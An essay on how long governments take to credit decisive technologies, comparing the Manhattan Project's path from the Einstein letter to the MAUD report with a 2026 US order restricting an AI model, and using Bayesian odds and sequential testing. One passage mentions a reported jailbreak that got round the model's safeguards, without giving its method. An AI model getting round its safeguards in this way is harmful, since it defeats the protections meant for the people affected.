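# How long governments take to believe in a decisive new technology, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

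## What recognition lag is and how to measure it

Recognition lag is the time from when a government first receives adequate evidence for a new technology to when its leaders treat the technology as real and important. It can last years or, apparently, days. The physicist Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium bombs on 2 August 1939 (*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*). Roosevelt approved an urgent research effort on the bomb 799 days later, on 9 October 1941. In June 2026, the US government acted on an AI model in less than four days. The AI company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, officials ordered the company to cut off every foreign national.

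The lag matters most for a decisive technology, meaning one that could settle a war or a strategic rivalry in favour of whoever has it first. Such a technology does a government little good until its leaders believe in it. Governments had to believe in the atomic bomb before it could be built, because nobody was going to build the plants with private money. With frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, a company can already be running a model while ministers still doubt what it can do, so the time they take to believe may be most of the delay before the government benefits.

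The 799 days and the three days measure different things, though. The first interval runs from a scientist's letter to a president's instruction, and the second from a commercial release to a legal order. To compare them fairly, we need to divide the path from claim to decision into stages.

### The four stages

| Stage | What has happened | Records that can date it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim arrives | Someone with the authority to act on the claim hears it, directly or through an adviser | A letter with a delivery date, a diary entry about a briefing |
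| Credited as real | Those in authority accept that the technology works or will work | An instruction to hurry, money for more than a study |
| Credited as decisive | They also accept that it would change the outcome of a conflict or rivalry | Priority over other programmes, a short list of people allowed to know |
| Use considered | They discuss using it, or threatening to use it, as a live option | Minutes, planning papers, memoirs |

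"Real" and "decisive" are separate beliefs because leaders can accept either one without the other. Few people needed persuading that a bomb able to destroy a whole port would matter, but they doubted whether anyone could make one. Einstein was guarded too. In the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprinted, he called such bombs conceivable, "though much less certain" than the chain reaction. Roosevelt nevertheless backed uranium research in October 1939. The US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* attributes this to his belief that the country could not risk Hitler alone having such weapons. So he had accepted "decisive if real" about two years before he had good grounds for "real". The third stage is complete only when leaders hold both beliefs.

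Early computers were the opposite case. The machines plainly worked, but officials could not see what would follow from them. Frontier AI has some of both difficulties. A demonstration can show that a model finds flaws in software, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that whether this tips the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on real-world barriers to exploiting the flaws. An official who has watched the demonstration may reasonably remain unsure whether it matters.

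Recognition lag excludes the time needed to build the technology, authorise its use, and carry out that use. The meeting of 9 October 1941 shows where recognition stops and authorisation begins. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's research office, to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back before starting production. Roosevelt approved Bush's next report in writing on 19 January 1942, 102 days after the meeting. Counting from Einstein's letter to Hiroshima would give six years, much of it spent on engineering.

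A quick action can also mislead, because governments can act before they believe a technology is decisive. The order of June 2026 is weak evidence of what officials thought about Fable 5. The government published neither the order nor the reason for it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a reported "jailbreak", a method of getting round the model's safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior official who blamed the company's handling of vulnerabilities. Neither explanation shows that officials judged the model decisive.

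The two acts also differed in cost. In November 1941 an American scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. A letter to one company costs the government almost nothing, at least up front, so a leader can send one on a suspicion that would never justify building a factory. The difference in cost probably explains some of the gap between 799 days and three, and that part of the gap is weak evidence of how fast officials change their minds.

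### Where the term comes from

The term "recognition lag" comes from economics. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the delay in any government response to a downturn into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Students now learn these as the recognition, implementation and impact lags, for instance in the textbook from Open Textbooks. Later writers tried to measure them. John Kareken and Robert Solow put the US central bank's recognition and decision lag at about three months, according to an abstract on SciSpace, and Willes (1967), in *The inside lags of monetary policy*, covered 1952 to 1960.

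Friedman observed that the recognition lag disappears when the response is automatic, as when tax receipts fall in a recession without anyone deciding that they should. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold agreed in advance. Frontier laboratories have adopted safety frameworks in which a specific dangerous capability triggers stricter protocols. This lets people argue about the response earlier and more calmly, although someone still has to accept that the model has crossed the threshold. Friedman also noted that the lag could be negative if officials could forecast accurately and act before the need arose, but he thought the record of forecasters ruled that out for the business cycle. Officials do sometimes believe in a new technology before the evidence supports it, and sometimes the technology never arrives.

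The analogy with recessions is weaker on dates. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research announces, after the fact, the month in which a recession began, but no committee does the same for the month in which the evidence for a new weapon became good enough.

### The starting event

Without a referee, the measured lag depends heavily on the starting event, which may be a letter, a calculation or a test. For the atomic bomb, the figure varies widely with the dates chosen. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, took Einstein's letter to the White House on 11 October 1939. The president was noncommittal that day, but at breakfast the next morning he agreed that atomic energy was worth exploring. The lag is one day if counted from the letter's delivery to that breakfast, but 1,244 days if counted from Einstein's signature to 28 December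 1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale production.

Neither figure is exactly a mistake, because both ends of the interval are matters of choice. According to the official history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project". The breakfast makes a poor end point because Roosevelt had conceded little by then. A week later Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, said that he had convened a board to "thoroughly investigate the possibilities", which suggests that he took the claim seriously but did not yet believe it.

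Even the 70 days before Sachs's visit are open to dispute. According to the Department of Energy, Roosevelt was preoccupied with Europe and took over two months to see Sachs after receiving the letter. According to the National Archives record for the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, the outbreak of war delayed Sachs, and Roosevelt did not have the letter until Sachs delivered it by hand on 11 October.

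The measured lag also depends on how one reads "adequate" in the definition. At the time of Einstein's letter, in August 1939, nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. By the time Bush briefed Roosevelt in October 1941, he could cite the findings of a British committee, known as MAUD, that a uranium bomb was feasible. If adequate evidence began with MAUD, the lag was a few months at most. Measuring from MAUD is the better test of whether officials were slow, because it shows how long they took to act on good evidence. Measuring from Einstein's letter shows how long a warning took to produce an urgent programme, which may be more useful to anybody who has only a warning to offer.

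The 2026 case has the same problem. The order came three days after the release of Fable 5, but 66 days after 7 April, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described an unreleased model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said it was then in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about that model, and the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that security measures follow demonstrated capability and not wait for wide deployment. If that is right, the lag for a government with early access should be counted from the demonstration rather than the release.

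### The hindsight problem

A government's delay in recognizing a decisive technology doesn't by itself show that its officials misjudged the evidence. Einstein's letter is famous because the bomb worked. Suppose ten inventors bring a ministry equally persuasive claims in the same year, and only one is right. An official who turns them all away is right about nine of them. Historians then write about the tenth inventor, date the ministry's delay from his first visit, and conclude that the official was slow. The delay was real and may have done great harm, but the official had no better evidence for the tenth claim than for the other nine.

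The same selection also biases the figures in another direction. A government that never came to believe has no end date, so it tends to drop out of any list of lags measured in days. Averaging only the completed cases therefore makes governments look quicker than they were. The two biases do not cancel predictably, and there are far too few cases to correct for them statistically.

Hindsight also changes how the evidence looks. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) expect that some initiatives that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will later look urgent and self-evident. They are probably right, but this doesn't help an official identify those initiatives now, because many ideas that seem infeasible stay that way. Their historical examples are more helpful. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions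 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take. Knowing that a trend exists is much weaker than believing a particular claim about what it will produce, and should not count as the second stage.

Each case therefore gives the date of each stage and the evidence that existed at that date. A total in days is meaningful only when both end points are given. The bomb's 799 days, for example, run from the signing of a cautious conjecture to an order for urgent research, by which time British scientists had judged the weapon feasible. The same rule applies to false credit, which is official belief in a technology that does not work or a threat that does not exist. Those cases give the date of the belief and the evidence the believers had.

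Beliefs leave fewer records than orders do, and the records vary in quality. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, because Bush wrote it five months after the October meeting and reminded Roosevelt, who could have contradicted him, of the meeting's date and the instruction to hurry. An unpublished order with undisclosed reasons is close to the weakest. When the records don't show when a stage occurred, it is better to give a range or leave the date blank than to guess.

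### Why the length matters

A developer with a short lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, can use a decisive capability only if leaders believe in it early enough to authorise and carry out its use before the lead is gone. In the worked example of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a developer is six months ahead and its rival needs twelve months to close the gap; a lag of 799 days would last more than twice as long as that window. A government also can't safely assume that it will extend the lead while it decides. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise that a burst of speed creates a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Belief can also come too late for leaders who want to hold the technology back. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI development even if, by then, they widely agree that restraint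 is necessary. AI chips are spreading to more countries, researchers keep publishing efficient ways to train models across scattered machines, and once a dangerous model exists nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

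## How much evidence a sceptical official needs

Most people who bring a government a new weapon are wrong about it. In 1915 the US Navy created the Naval Consulting Board, a panel of civilian engineers and inventors with Thomas Edison in the chair, and during the First World War the public sent in about 110,000 ideas. Scott (1920), in *Naval Consulting Board of the United States*, reported what a sample of them contained. About 75 percent were amateurish attempts at problems the writers only partly understood. The other 25 percent had some merit, but 16 percent of the whole were old or no better than existing devices, and 7 percent were impracticable. That leaves 2 percent, half of them Army inventions and half still in development. According to the National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness*, the subcommittees received only 110 ideas for evaluation, and one went into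 production during the war, a simulated pilot's seat for training airmen. (The same page puts the total at about 11,000, but Scott and the U.S. Navy both give the larger figure.)

During the Second World War, the National Inventors Council, a federal board, examined 29,300 inventions in its first months. Time's *Crackpot Holiday* describes a bomb full of skunk musk, meant to sicken an enemy crew until the Americans could board their ship. The Army and Navy accepted some of the other ideas.

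Officials could not have picked out the good ideas by the tone of the letters. Scott reported that only 1 percent of the earlier letters seemed to come from crazy people, and about nine in ten seemed to be written by someone fairly well educated. The writer's occupation was a better guide. Scott concluded that only people at the frontier of a field were likely to find anything new, so a claim from Einstein deserved more attention than one from the old miner who sent the board a sketch of an unsinkable ship. But officials rarely have a record of how often leading scientists are right about weapons nobody has built, so they have to guess the starting probability of such a claim.

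### The odds calculation

Given a starting probability, an official can work out how far a new piece of evidence should move it. The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, and 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

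The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of experiments at the CIA, Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and the odds of war double. When several pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst multiplies the prior odds by each ratio in turn.

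Suppose an official gives a claimed weapon a 1 percent chance of being real and wants to reach 80 percent. She needs a combined ratio of 4 ÷ (1/99), which is 396. If each favourable report has a ratio of 3, five are too few and six are enough:

| Independent reports, ratio 3 each | Combined ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% |
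| 4 | 81 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 | 88% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 96% |

She needs far fewer reports if there is also a witnessed test with a ratio of 100. The test alone raises her confidence to about 50 percent, and two ordinary reports then raise it to 90.

The table shows one reason why official disbelief can look like stubbornness and then end suddenly. Each report multiplies the official's odds by the same amount, so she is as open to the first as to the fifth. But the first two raise her belief only from 1 percent to 8 percent, and an inventor waiting outside her office would see no change. The next three raise it to 71 percent.

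The number of reports needed also depends on the official's prior. An official who starts at 0.1 percent needs eight reports to pass 80 percent, while one who starts at 10 percent needs four. Two competent people can therefore read the same file and disagree for months without either making an error. No number of reports will move an official who starts at exactly zero, because updating multiplies the prior.

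The ratio of 100 for a test is a judgement too. It assumes that a real device always passes and that a fake or mistaken one passes one time in a hundred, through fraud or luck. If the official thinks an inventor could rig one test in ten, the ratio is only 10, and the test plus two reports leave her 48 percent confident that the device is real. So it matters who chooses the site and takes the readings. It helped that a government observer attended the Daventry radar test of 1935.

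Zlotnick describes two ways in which good evidence fails to change a careful analyst's mind. In one, a big power threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, the analyst who doubts an invasion thinks the big power is applying pressure to get its way without fighting. A government doing that would also move its troops, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the analyst's view doesn't change. Similarly, an official might believe that a new weapon works in a laboratory but that nobody can build it at a useful size. A second laboratory success is nearly as likely under that belief as under the inventor's, so it shouldn't change the official's mind much, but a pilot plant might.

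In Zlotnick's other case, Cuban refugees said in 1962 that they had seen objects like missiles near Havana. Analysts doubted the refugees partly because the Soviet Union seemed unlikely to do something as foolish as shipping missiles there. An analyst who reasons this way counts the low prior twice, first as the starting odds and again as a reason to discount the witnesses. The second use is sometimes fair, since people who report implausible things are often unreliable. But an official who discounts every witness this way will not be convinced by any number of them.

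### Reports that share a source

Six reports with a ratio of 3 each combine to a ratio of 729 only if they are independent. If all six trace back to one person, the last five add almost nothing, and the official's estimate should be about 3 percent. If she does not know about the common source and multiplies all six ratios, her estimate will be 88 percent.

American intelligence on Iraq before 2003 went wrong partly because repeated reports from one source looked like independent confirmation. Virtually all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) found that short daily reports on one topic seem to confirm one another even when they share a source. The commissioners wrote that the president's daily briefs had "left an impression of many corroborating reports"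 (reprinted in White House 2005). More briefings could have strengthened that impression, because each would have seemed to contain new information.

Wide public agreement can have the same flaw. Scott says the Naval Consulting Board's examiners learned to predict their mail. After newspapers reported that a merchant ship had been torpedoed, many proposals for nets and plates arrived within days, because the senders had all read the same story.

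*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on the logic of intelligence from human sources, first treats a claim as losing reliability each time someone passes it on. If the first source is 50 percent reliable and a second passes the information on with 90 percent reliability, the result is 45 percent reliable. By that reasoning, a sponsor, who carries a claim to a leader and vouches for it, adds nothing by carrying it. But if the sponsor has the expertise to check the claim, their judgement is further evidence, with its own ratio.

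Agreement between independent sources can be much stronger evidence than their individual reliability suggests. The essay imagines asking a person to guess a seven-digit number he cannot remember, then asking a second person who has never spoken to the first. If both give the same number, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million, even though neither man trusts his own answer. Detailed technical results are somewhat similar. Two teams that separately calculate the same unexpected quantity give an official much stronger evidence than two endorsements do, which is why the British MAUD findings could carry so much weight in Washington.

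Separate sources may still agree only because they want the same thing. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Maronite sources assured Israeli intelligence that the population would welcome Israeli troops as liberators. They had an interest in the invasion and would probably have said this whether or not it was true. Inventors hoping for a contract also share an interest, as do companies selling the same kind of product. An official learns more from a witness who loses something by confirming the claim.

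### When acting is worth the cost

An official does not need to be sure before she acts. How sure she needs to be depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of acting on a false claim and B the loss from ignoring a true one. If she acts, her expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If she ignores the claim, it is p × B. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

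p > C / (C + B)

The action threshold is how probable it must be that a technology is real before an official should act. If missing a real technology would be 19 times as bad as wasting a small research grant, the threshold for the grant is 1/20, or 5 percent, and two reports are enough to pass it. Now suppose the decision is whether to issue an ultimatum that rests on a weapon nobody has used before, and that acting on a false claim would be 19 times as bad as missing the chance. The threshold is then 95 percent, and the official needs seven reports. She can consistently fund the research and refuse to issue the ultimatum on the same evidence. If independent reports arrive every two months, the grant comes after four months and the ultimatum after fourteen.

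When B is enormous, the formula gives odd results if C counts only the grant. If a few thousand dollars is weighed against the loss of a war, the threshold drops so low that the official should fund nearly all of the 110,000 letters. She can't, because C also includes the better proposal she could have funded instead and the hours her few competent experts spend on each letter.

An official can often pay for a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probability thresholds for physicians, who face the same choice. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats at once, and in between the doctor orders a test. For a perfectly reliable test that costs K, the lower threshold is K/B and the upper is 1 − K/C. If C and B are both 100 and the test costs 1, an official should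 test whenever the probability is between 1 and 99 percent. Without a test, she would act above 50 percent. Cheap tests therefore justify taking very doubtful claims seriously. Roosevelt chose this middle option in October 1941, when he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and come back.

### Multiplying "real" by "decisive"

So far the claim has been only that a technology works. A leader considering a decisive use must also believe that it would change the outcome, and the two probabilities multiply. If she is 95 percent sure that the technology works, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it would be decisive if it does, the probability she gives to both is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38 percent.

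More proof that the technology works will barely raise the official's overall confidence. Even if she became certain of it, she would reach only 40 percent. To reach 80 percent while staying at 95 on whether the technology works, she has to go from 40 percent to about 84 on its consequences, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. Two independent reports on the consequences, each with a ratio of 3, would be enough. To reach the 95 percent threshold for a drastic use, she would need about 97.5 percent on each question if she were equally confident on both.

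A test usually settles only whether a technology works. It says little about whether the technology is decisive, because one that changes little will pass as easily as one that wins a war, so the likelihood ratio of a successful test on that question is close to 1. The test also takes place at a chosen site with nobody trying to defeat the technology. Whether the technology is decisive depends on how many copies a country can field and how soon, how its rival responds, and whether the armed forces know how to use it. Officials learn about these things from trials with troops, exercises and people who know the rival well, but this evidence tends to be weak because it depends on the designers' assumptions. For the atomic bomb, the probability that a working weapon would be decisive was high from the start, so proof that it worked was nearly all a leader needed.

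### When to stop gathering evidence

An official who can always ask for one more report needs a rule for stopping. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked one out during the Second World War, for uses such as inspecting factory output. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), the investigator first decides what risk of each wrong choice she will tolerate, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. She multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the cases as they arrive. If α is the risk of accepting a false claim and β the risk of rejecting a true one, she accepts the claim when the product reaches about (1 − β)/α, rejects it when the product falls to about β/(1 − α), and otherwise collects another case.

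Suppose the official allows a 1 percent risk of accepting a false claim (α) and a 10 percent risk of rejecting a true one (β). She accepts when the combined likelihood ratio reaches 90 and rejects when it falls to about 0.1. If a report comes out favourable three times in four when the claim is true and one time in four when it is false, each favourable report multiplies the ratio by 3 and each unfavourable one divides it by 3. She therefore accepts when favourable reports lead by five and rejects when unfavourable ones lead by three. On average this takes her about nine reports if the claim is true and six if it is false. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average. Even with the best possible procedure, then, she takes longer on average to accept a true claim than to reject a false one, because she has chosen to guard more against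 false belief.

The two error risks she accepts should depend on her prior and on the decision she faces. If she starts out 1 percent confident, she will be 71 percent confident once favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by five. That is more than enough for a research grant but far too little for an ultimatum, for which she should keep gathering reports until she reaches 95 percent.

The analogy with the factory weakens when time is short. An inspector can take another item off the line whenever he likes, but an official has to wait for someone to do an experiment. Meanwhile her lead over a rival shrinks, and so does B, the value of believing. If B falls from 90 to 30 while C stays at 10, the action threshold rises from 10 percent to 25. The evidence may then improve without strengthening the case for acting. When the claim is about a rival's weapon, waiting can instead lower the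 threshold, because each month without a defence increases the harm of having ignored a true warning.

### Signals and noise

Wald's official receives only relevant reports, one at a time, but real officials have to pick the relevant ones out of a pile. The classic study of this problem is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the nonprofit RAND Corporation. She asked why the United States did not foresee Japan's attack in 1941 although it held evidence of one. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) credits her with the explanation that officials missed the signals amid the noise. Signals are evidence of what is going to happen, and noise is everything else that arrives with it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, the book influenced the final report of the 9/11 Commission four decades later.

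Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor* describes how the evidence was scattered across several agencies, while other signals pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy delayed some pieces, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that earlier false alarms had made America less alert, and that planners struggled to believe Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In the odds calculation, the planners had a low prior, and false alarms had lowered the likelihood ratio of any new warning.

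Officials are right, up to a point, to discount a source of false alarms. Suppose a source raises the alarm in nine out of ten real emergencies and on three out of ten quiet occasions. The ratio is 3, and an official who starts out 1 percent sure of an emergency needs six such independent warnings to pass 80 percent. If the source turns out to raise the alarm on six out of ten quiet occasions, the ratio is 1.5 and the official needs fifteen. People who exaggerate a technology early on therefore make it harder for whoever is right about it later to convince officials.

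The foreword to the book blames "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with dangers that are familiar rather than likely. An official with this fault has never assigned the claim a probability, so evidence for it looks to her like noise about something else. Unlike an official with a low prior, she needs somebody to raise the possibility before the evidence comes in, even if they can't yet prove it.

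Wohlstetter advised assuming that warnings will be ambiguous. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*, she recommends preparing actions in advance that are "right and feasible in response to ambiguous signals", including signals that may be false. An action that does little harm if the warning is false has a low C and therefore a low threshold. Officials can take it years before they believe the warning strongly enough to do anything drastic.

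Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor also has the hindsight problem, because she studied a warning that came true. Zlotnick noted that testing his method on current events would avoid hindsight. But the status quo continues on most days, so analysts would need a great many trials to catch a few surprises, and a few successes would prove little.

### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes that one person sees all the evidence, which seldom happens in government. Suppose six offices each receive a different one of six independent reports. Each office would put the probability at 3 percent, too low to justify even a small grant, and would reasonably do nothing. Someone who had read all six reports would put it at 88 percent. Wohlstetter found that nobody at the centre had combined the evidence in 1941. Over Iraq, the failure to share information had the opposite effect, making a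 false claim look stronger. Serious doubts about Curveball became known inside the intelligence agencies but never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to strip questionable material from his speech to the United Nations. A sponsor with access to several offices can therefore matter more for that access than for eloquence.

Officials also do not update as the rule requires. The WMD Commission found that analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq had kept hidden weapons, and came to presume it was true. They ended up demanding proof that the weapons did not exist, and they read contradictory facts as signs of concealment. This reasoning is inconsistent with Bayes' theorem, because if finding a fact would raise the odds of a claim, then looking for it and failing to find it must lower them, at least a little. The commissioners found no evidence of political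 pressure behind the analysts' judgements, so people can make this mistake even when they are only trying to get the answer right.

Zlotnick's critics objected that analysts would never agree on the exact ratio for a piece of evidence. He replied that they disagree just as much when they use words, and that numbers at least bring the disagreement into the open. That seems right, but the method then only shows where people differ, and somebody still has to settle the difference. The CIA's experience with it was mixed. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three trial projects, of which the one on the Middle East was the most complex and gave the least satisfying results. A claim about a new technology, with few precedents and a rival hiding its progress, is probably closer to that case than to the simpler ones.

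An official may also set up a process for hearing inventors for reasons that have little to do with finding the good ones. According to the Edison Papers' *Naval Consulting Board*, the board's greatest success was political. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who wanted Woodrow Wilson to win a second term in 1916, saw the board as a way to ally with Edison, a lifelong Republican and a national hero.

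Rivalry between departments can work against a claim in the same way, since a service that could lose money or status if a new weapon succeeds has reason to look hard for flaws. The model can capture some of this as a change in C and B. An official who funds a failed project will probably have to answer for it, while one who ignores a good idea may never hear of it again. Suppose the research grant has a national threshold of 5 percent, but being wrong either way would be equally bad for the official's own career. Her personal threshold is then 50 percent, and she will wait for five reports when the country needed her to act after two.

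## From the Einstein–Szilard letter to a bomb programme, and the same physics in three other governments

The US government first heard that uranium might have a military use in March 1939, five months before Einstein signed his letter. Physicists had announced nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy, only that January. George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, a physicist newly arrived from Italy. Nothing came of the meeting except that, according to Henry Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, published in 1945, the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed.

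The Navy had little evidence to go by. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that cause more than one further fission. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that several physicists saw the possibility within about a week of one another. But a French team did not publish the measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons until 22 April, a month after Fermi's visit.

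Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, then looked for a way to bypass the departments. In July he and his compatriot Eugene Wigner went to Einstein, and the three then went to Sachs. This gave the claim a famous signature and a sponsor with access to the White House, but no better evidence. Einstein told Roosevelt that he knew of Fermi and Szilard's work "in manuscript", so he was vouching for other people's results. He wrote that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, and that an enemy might have to bring it into a port by boat.

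Sachs's wait until 11 October took 70 of the 799 days, but things then moved quickly for a while. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, consisting of Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, and one ordnance officer each from the Army and the Navy. They met on 21 October with Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist. On 1 November they reported to the president that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided $6,000, and Briggs reported the transfer on 20 February 1940, 111 days after the recommendation.

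### What the graphite could prove

Fermi and Szilard wanted the graphite for a reactor. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily, and slow neutrons split it best. Graphite slows neutrons down, but its carbon also absorbs some, and nobody knew how many.

The experiment was a sensible one, but it tested the wrong thing for anyone who wanted to know about bombs. In a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, Ord explains, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted, and the weapon would fizzle. He adds that the American programme did not notice this for two years, until the British pointed it out. A good result from the graphite was therefore nearly as likely if bombs were impossible as if they were possible, and it should hardly have changed an official's mind about them. (Reactors later turned out to be a way of making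 plutonium, a second material for bombs, but American chemists isolated plutonium only in early 1941.)

By the committee's next meeting, on 28 April 1940, physicists had confirmed that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. The members had also heard that the Germans had set aside a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research. Most of those present seem to have wanted faster work, but they made no recommendation because the graphite result was due soon. It arrived within weeks and was favourable. On 15 June a group of advisers proposed spending $140,000, with $40,000 for measurements and $100,000 for uranium metal and graphite.

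Before anyone could act on this, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, led by Vannevar Bush, and put the Uranium Committee under it. Briggs remained chairman of the Uranium Committee. Its new members were American scientists, and none of the refugees who had brought the claim to the government was a member, although one member, Gregory Breit, often consulted Wigner and Teller. Columbia got a $40,000 contract on 8 November 1940, 146 days after the advisers had met. Until then the physicists had spent about $3,200 of the original $6,000.

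In November 1941 officials still had less confidence in the bomb than in radar. They had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, which Smyth compared with the several million dollars that the same organisation had approved for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The calculation in Birmingham

The argument that eventually persuaded the American government began as a few pages of calculations. Otto Frisch, who had helped work out the theory of fission, and Rudolf Peierls were refugees at the University of Birmingham, where they lacked the clearance to join the laboratory's radar work. Earlier estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb were in tons because they assumed natural uranium. Frisch asked how much a bomb would need if someone could separate out pure uranium-235.

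The amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs depends on how far a fast neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. If the lump of metal is too small, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies. The smallest lump that can sustain the reaction is the critical mass. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, took the average distance to be 2.6 centimetres and calculated that a sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres, 0.8 times that distance, would be critical. Such a sphere weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested a bomb of about one kilogram. In a covering paper for non-physicists, they compared its energy to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite and thought the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city.

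The 600-gram estimate was far too low. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, some 77 times as much. Small errors in the physics produce large errors in the mass, because the mass grows with the cube of the radius. In 1941 American physicists favoured a value for how easily a nucleus splits that was three-tenths of the one Frisch and Peierls had assumed. Substituting it makes the radius 3.3 times as long and the mass 37 times as great, or about 22 kilograms.

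Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound, and for an official's purposes it was. The memorandum changed the expected weapon from one that might need a ship to one that a bomber could deliver. The correct figure of 46 kilograms would have done the same, since an aircraft can carry that much metal. The error probably helped, though, because a plant that has to separate one kilogram of a rare isotope sounds much more feasible than one that has to separate 46.

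The memorandum went through Mark Oliphant, the Australian who ran the Birmingham laboratory, to Henry Tizard, one of the British government's senior scientific advisers. The year before, Tizard had put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. An official who started from those odds would have needed twelve independent reports of the kind described in the previous section to become more than 80 percent confident that a bomb was possible. Tizard's response took little time or effort. He passed the paper to George Thomson, a physicist who had just given up on getting a chain reaction from natural uranium, and by 10 April 1940 Thomson was chairing the first meeting of what became the MAUD Committee.

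### The MAUD report

The MAUD Committee took fifteen months to produce *Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941), which is dated July 1941 (the 15th, according to Smyth). Its members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought that a bomb containing 25 pounds of uranium-235 (about 11 kilograms) would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT and leave the area dangerously radioactive for a long time. To illustrate such an explosion, they described the munitions ship that blew up at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917, causing almost complete destruction for about three-quarters of a mile in every direction.

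A plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The committee called the scheme practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war", and recommended giving it the highest priority. In this report's terms, it was asking ministers to believe the bomb was both real and decisive.

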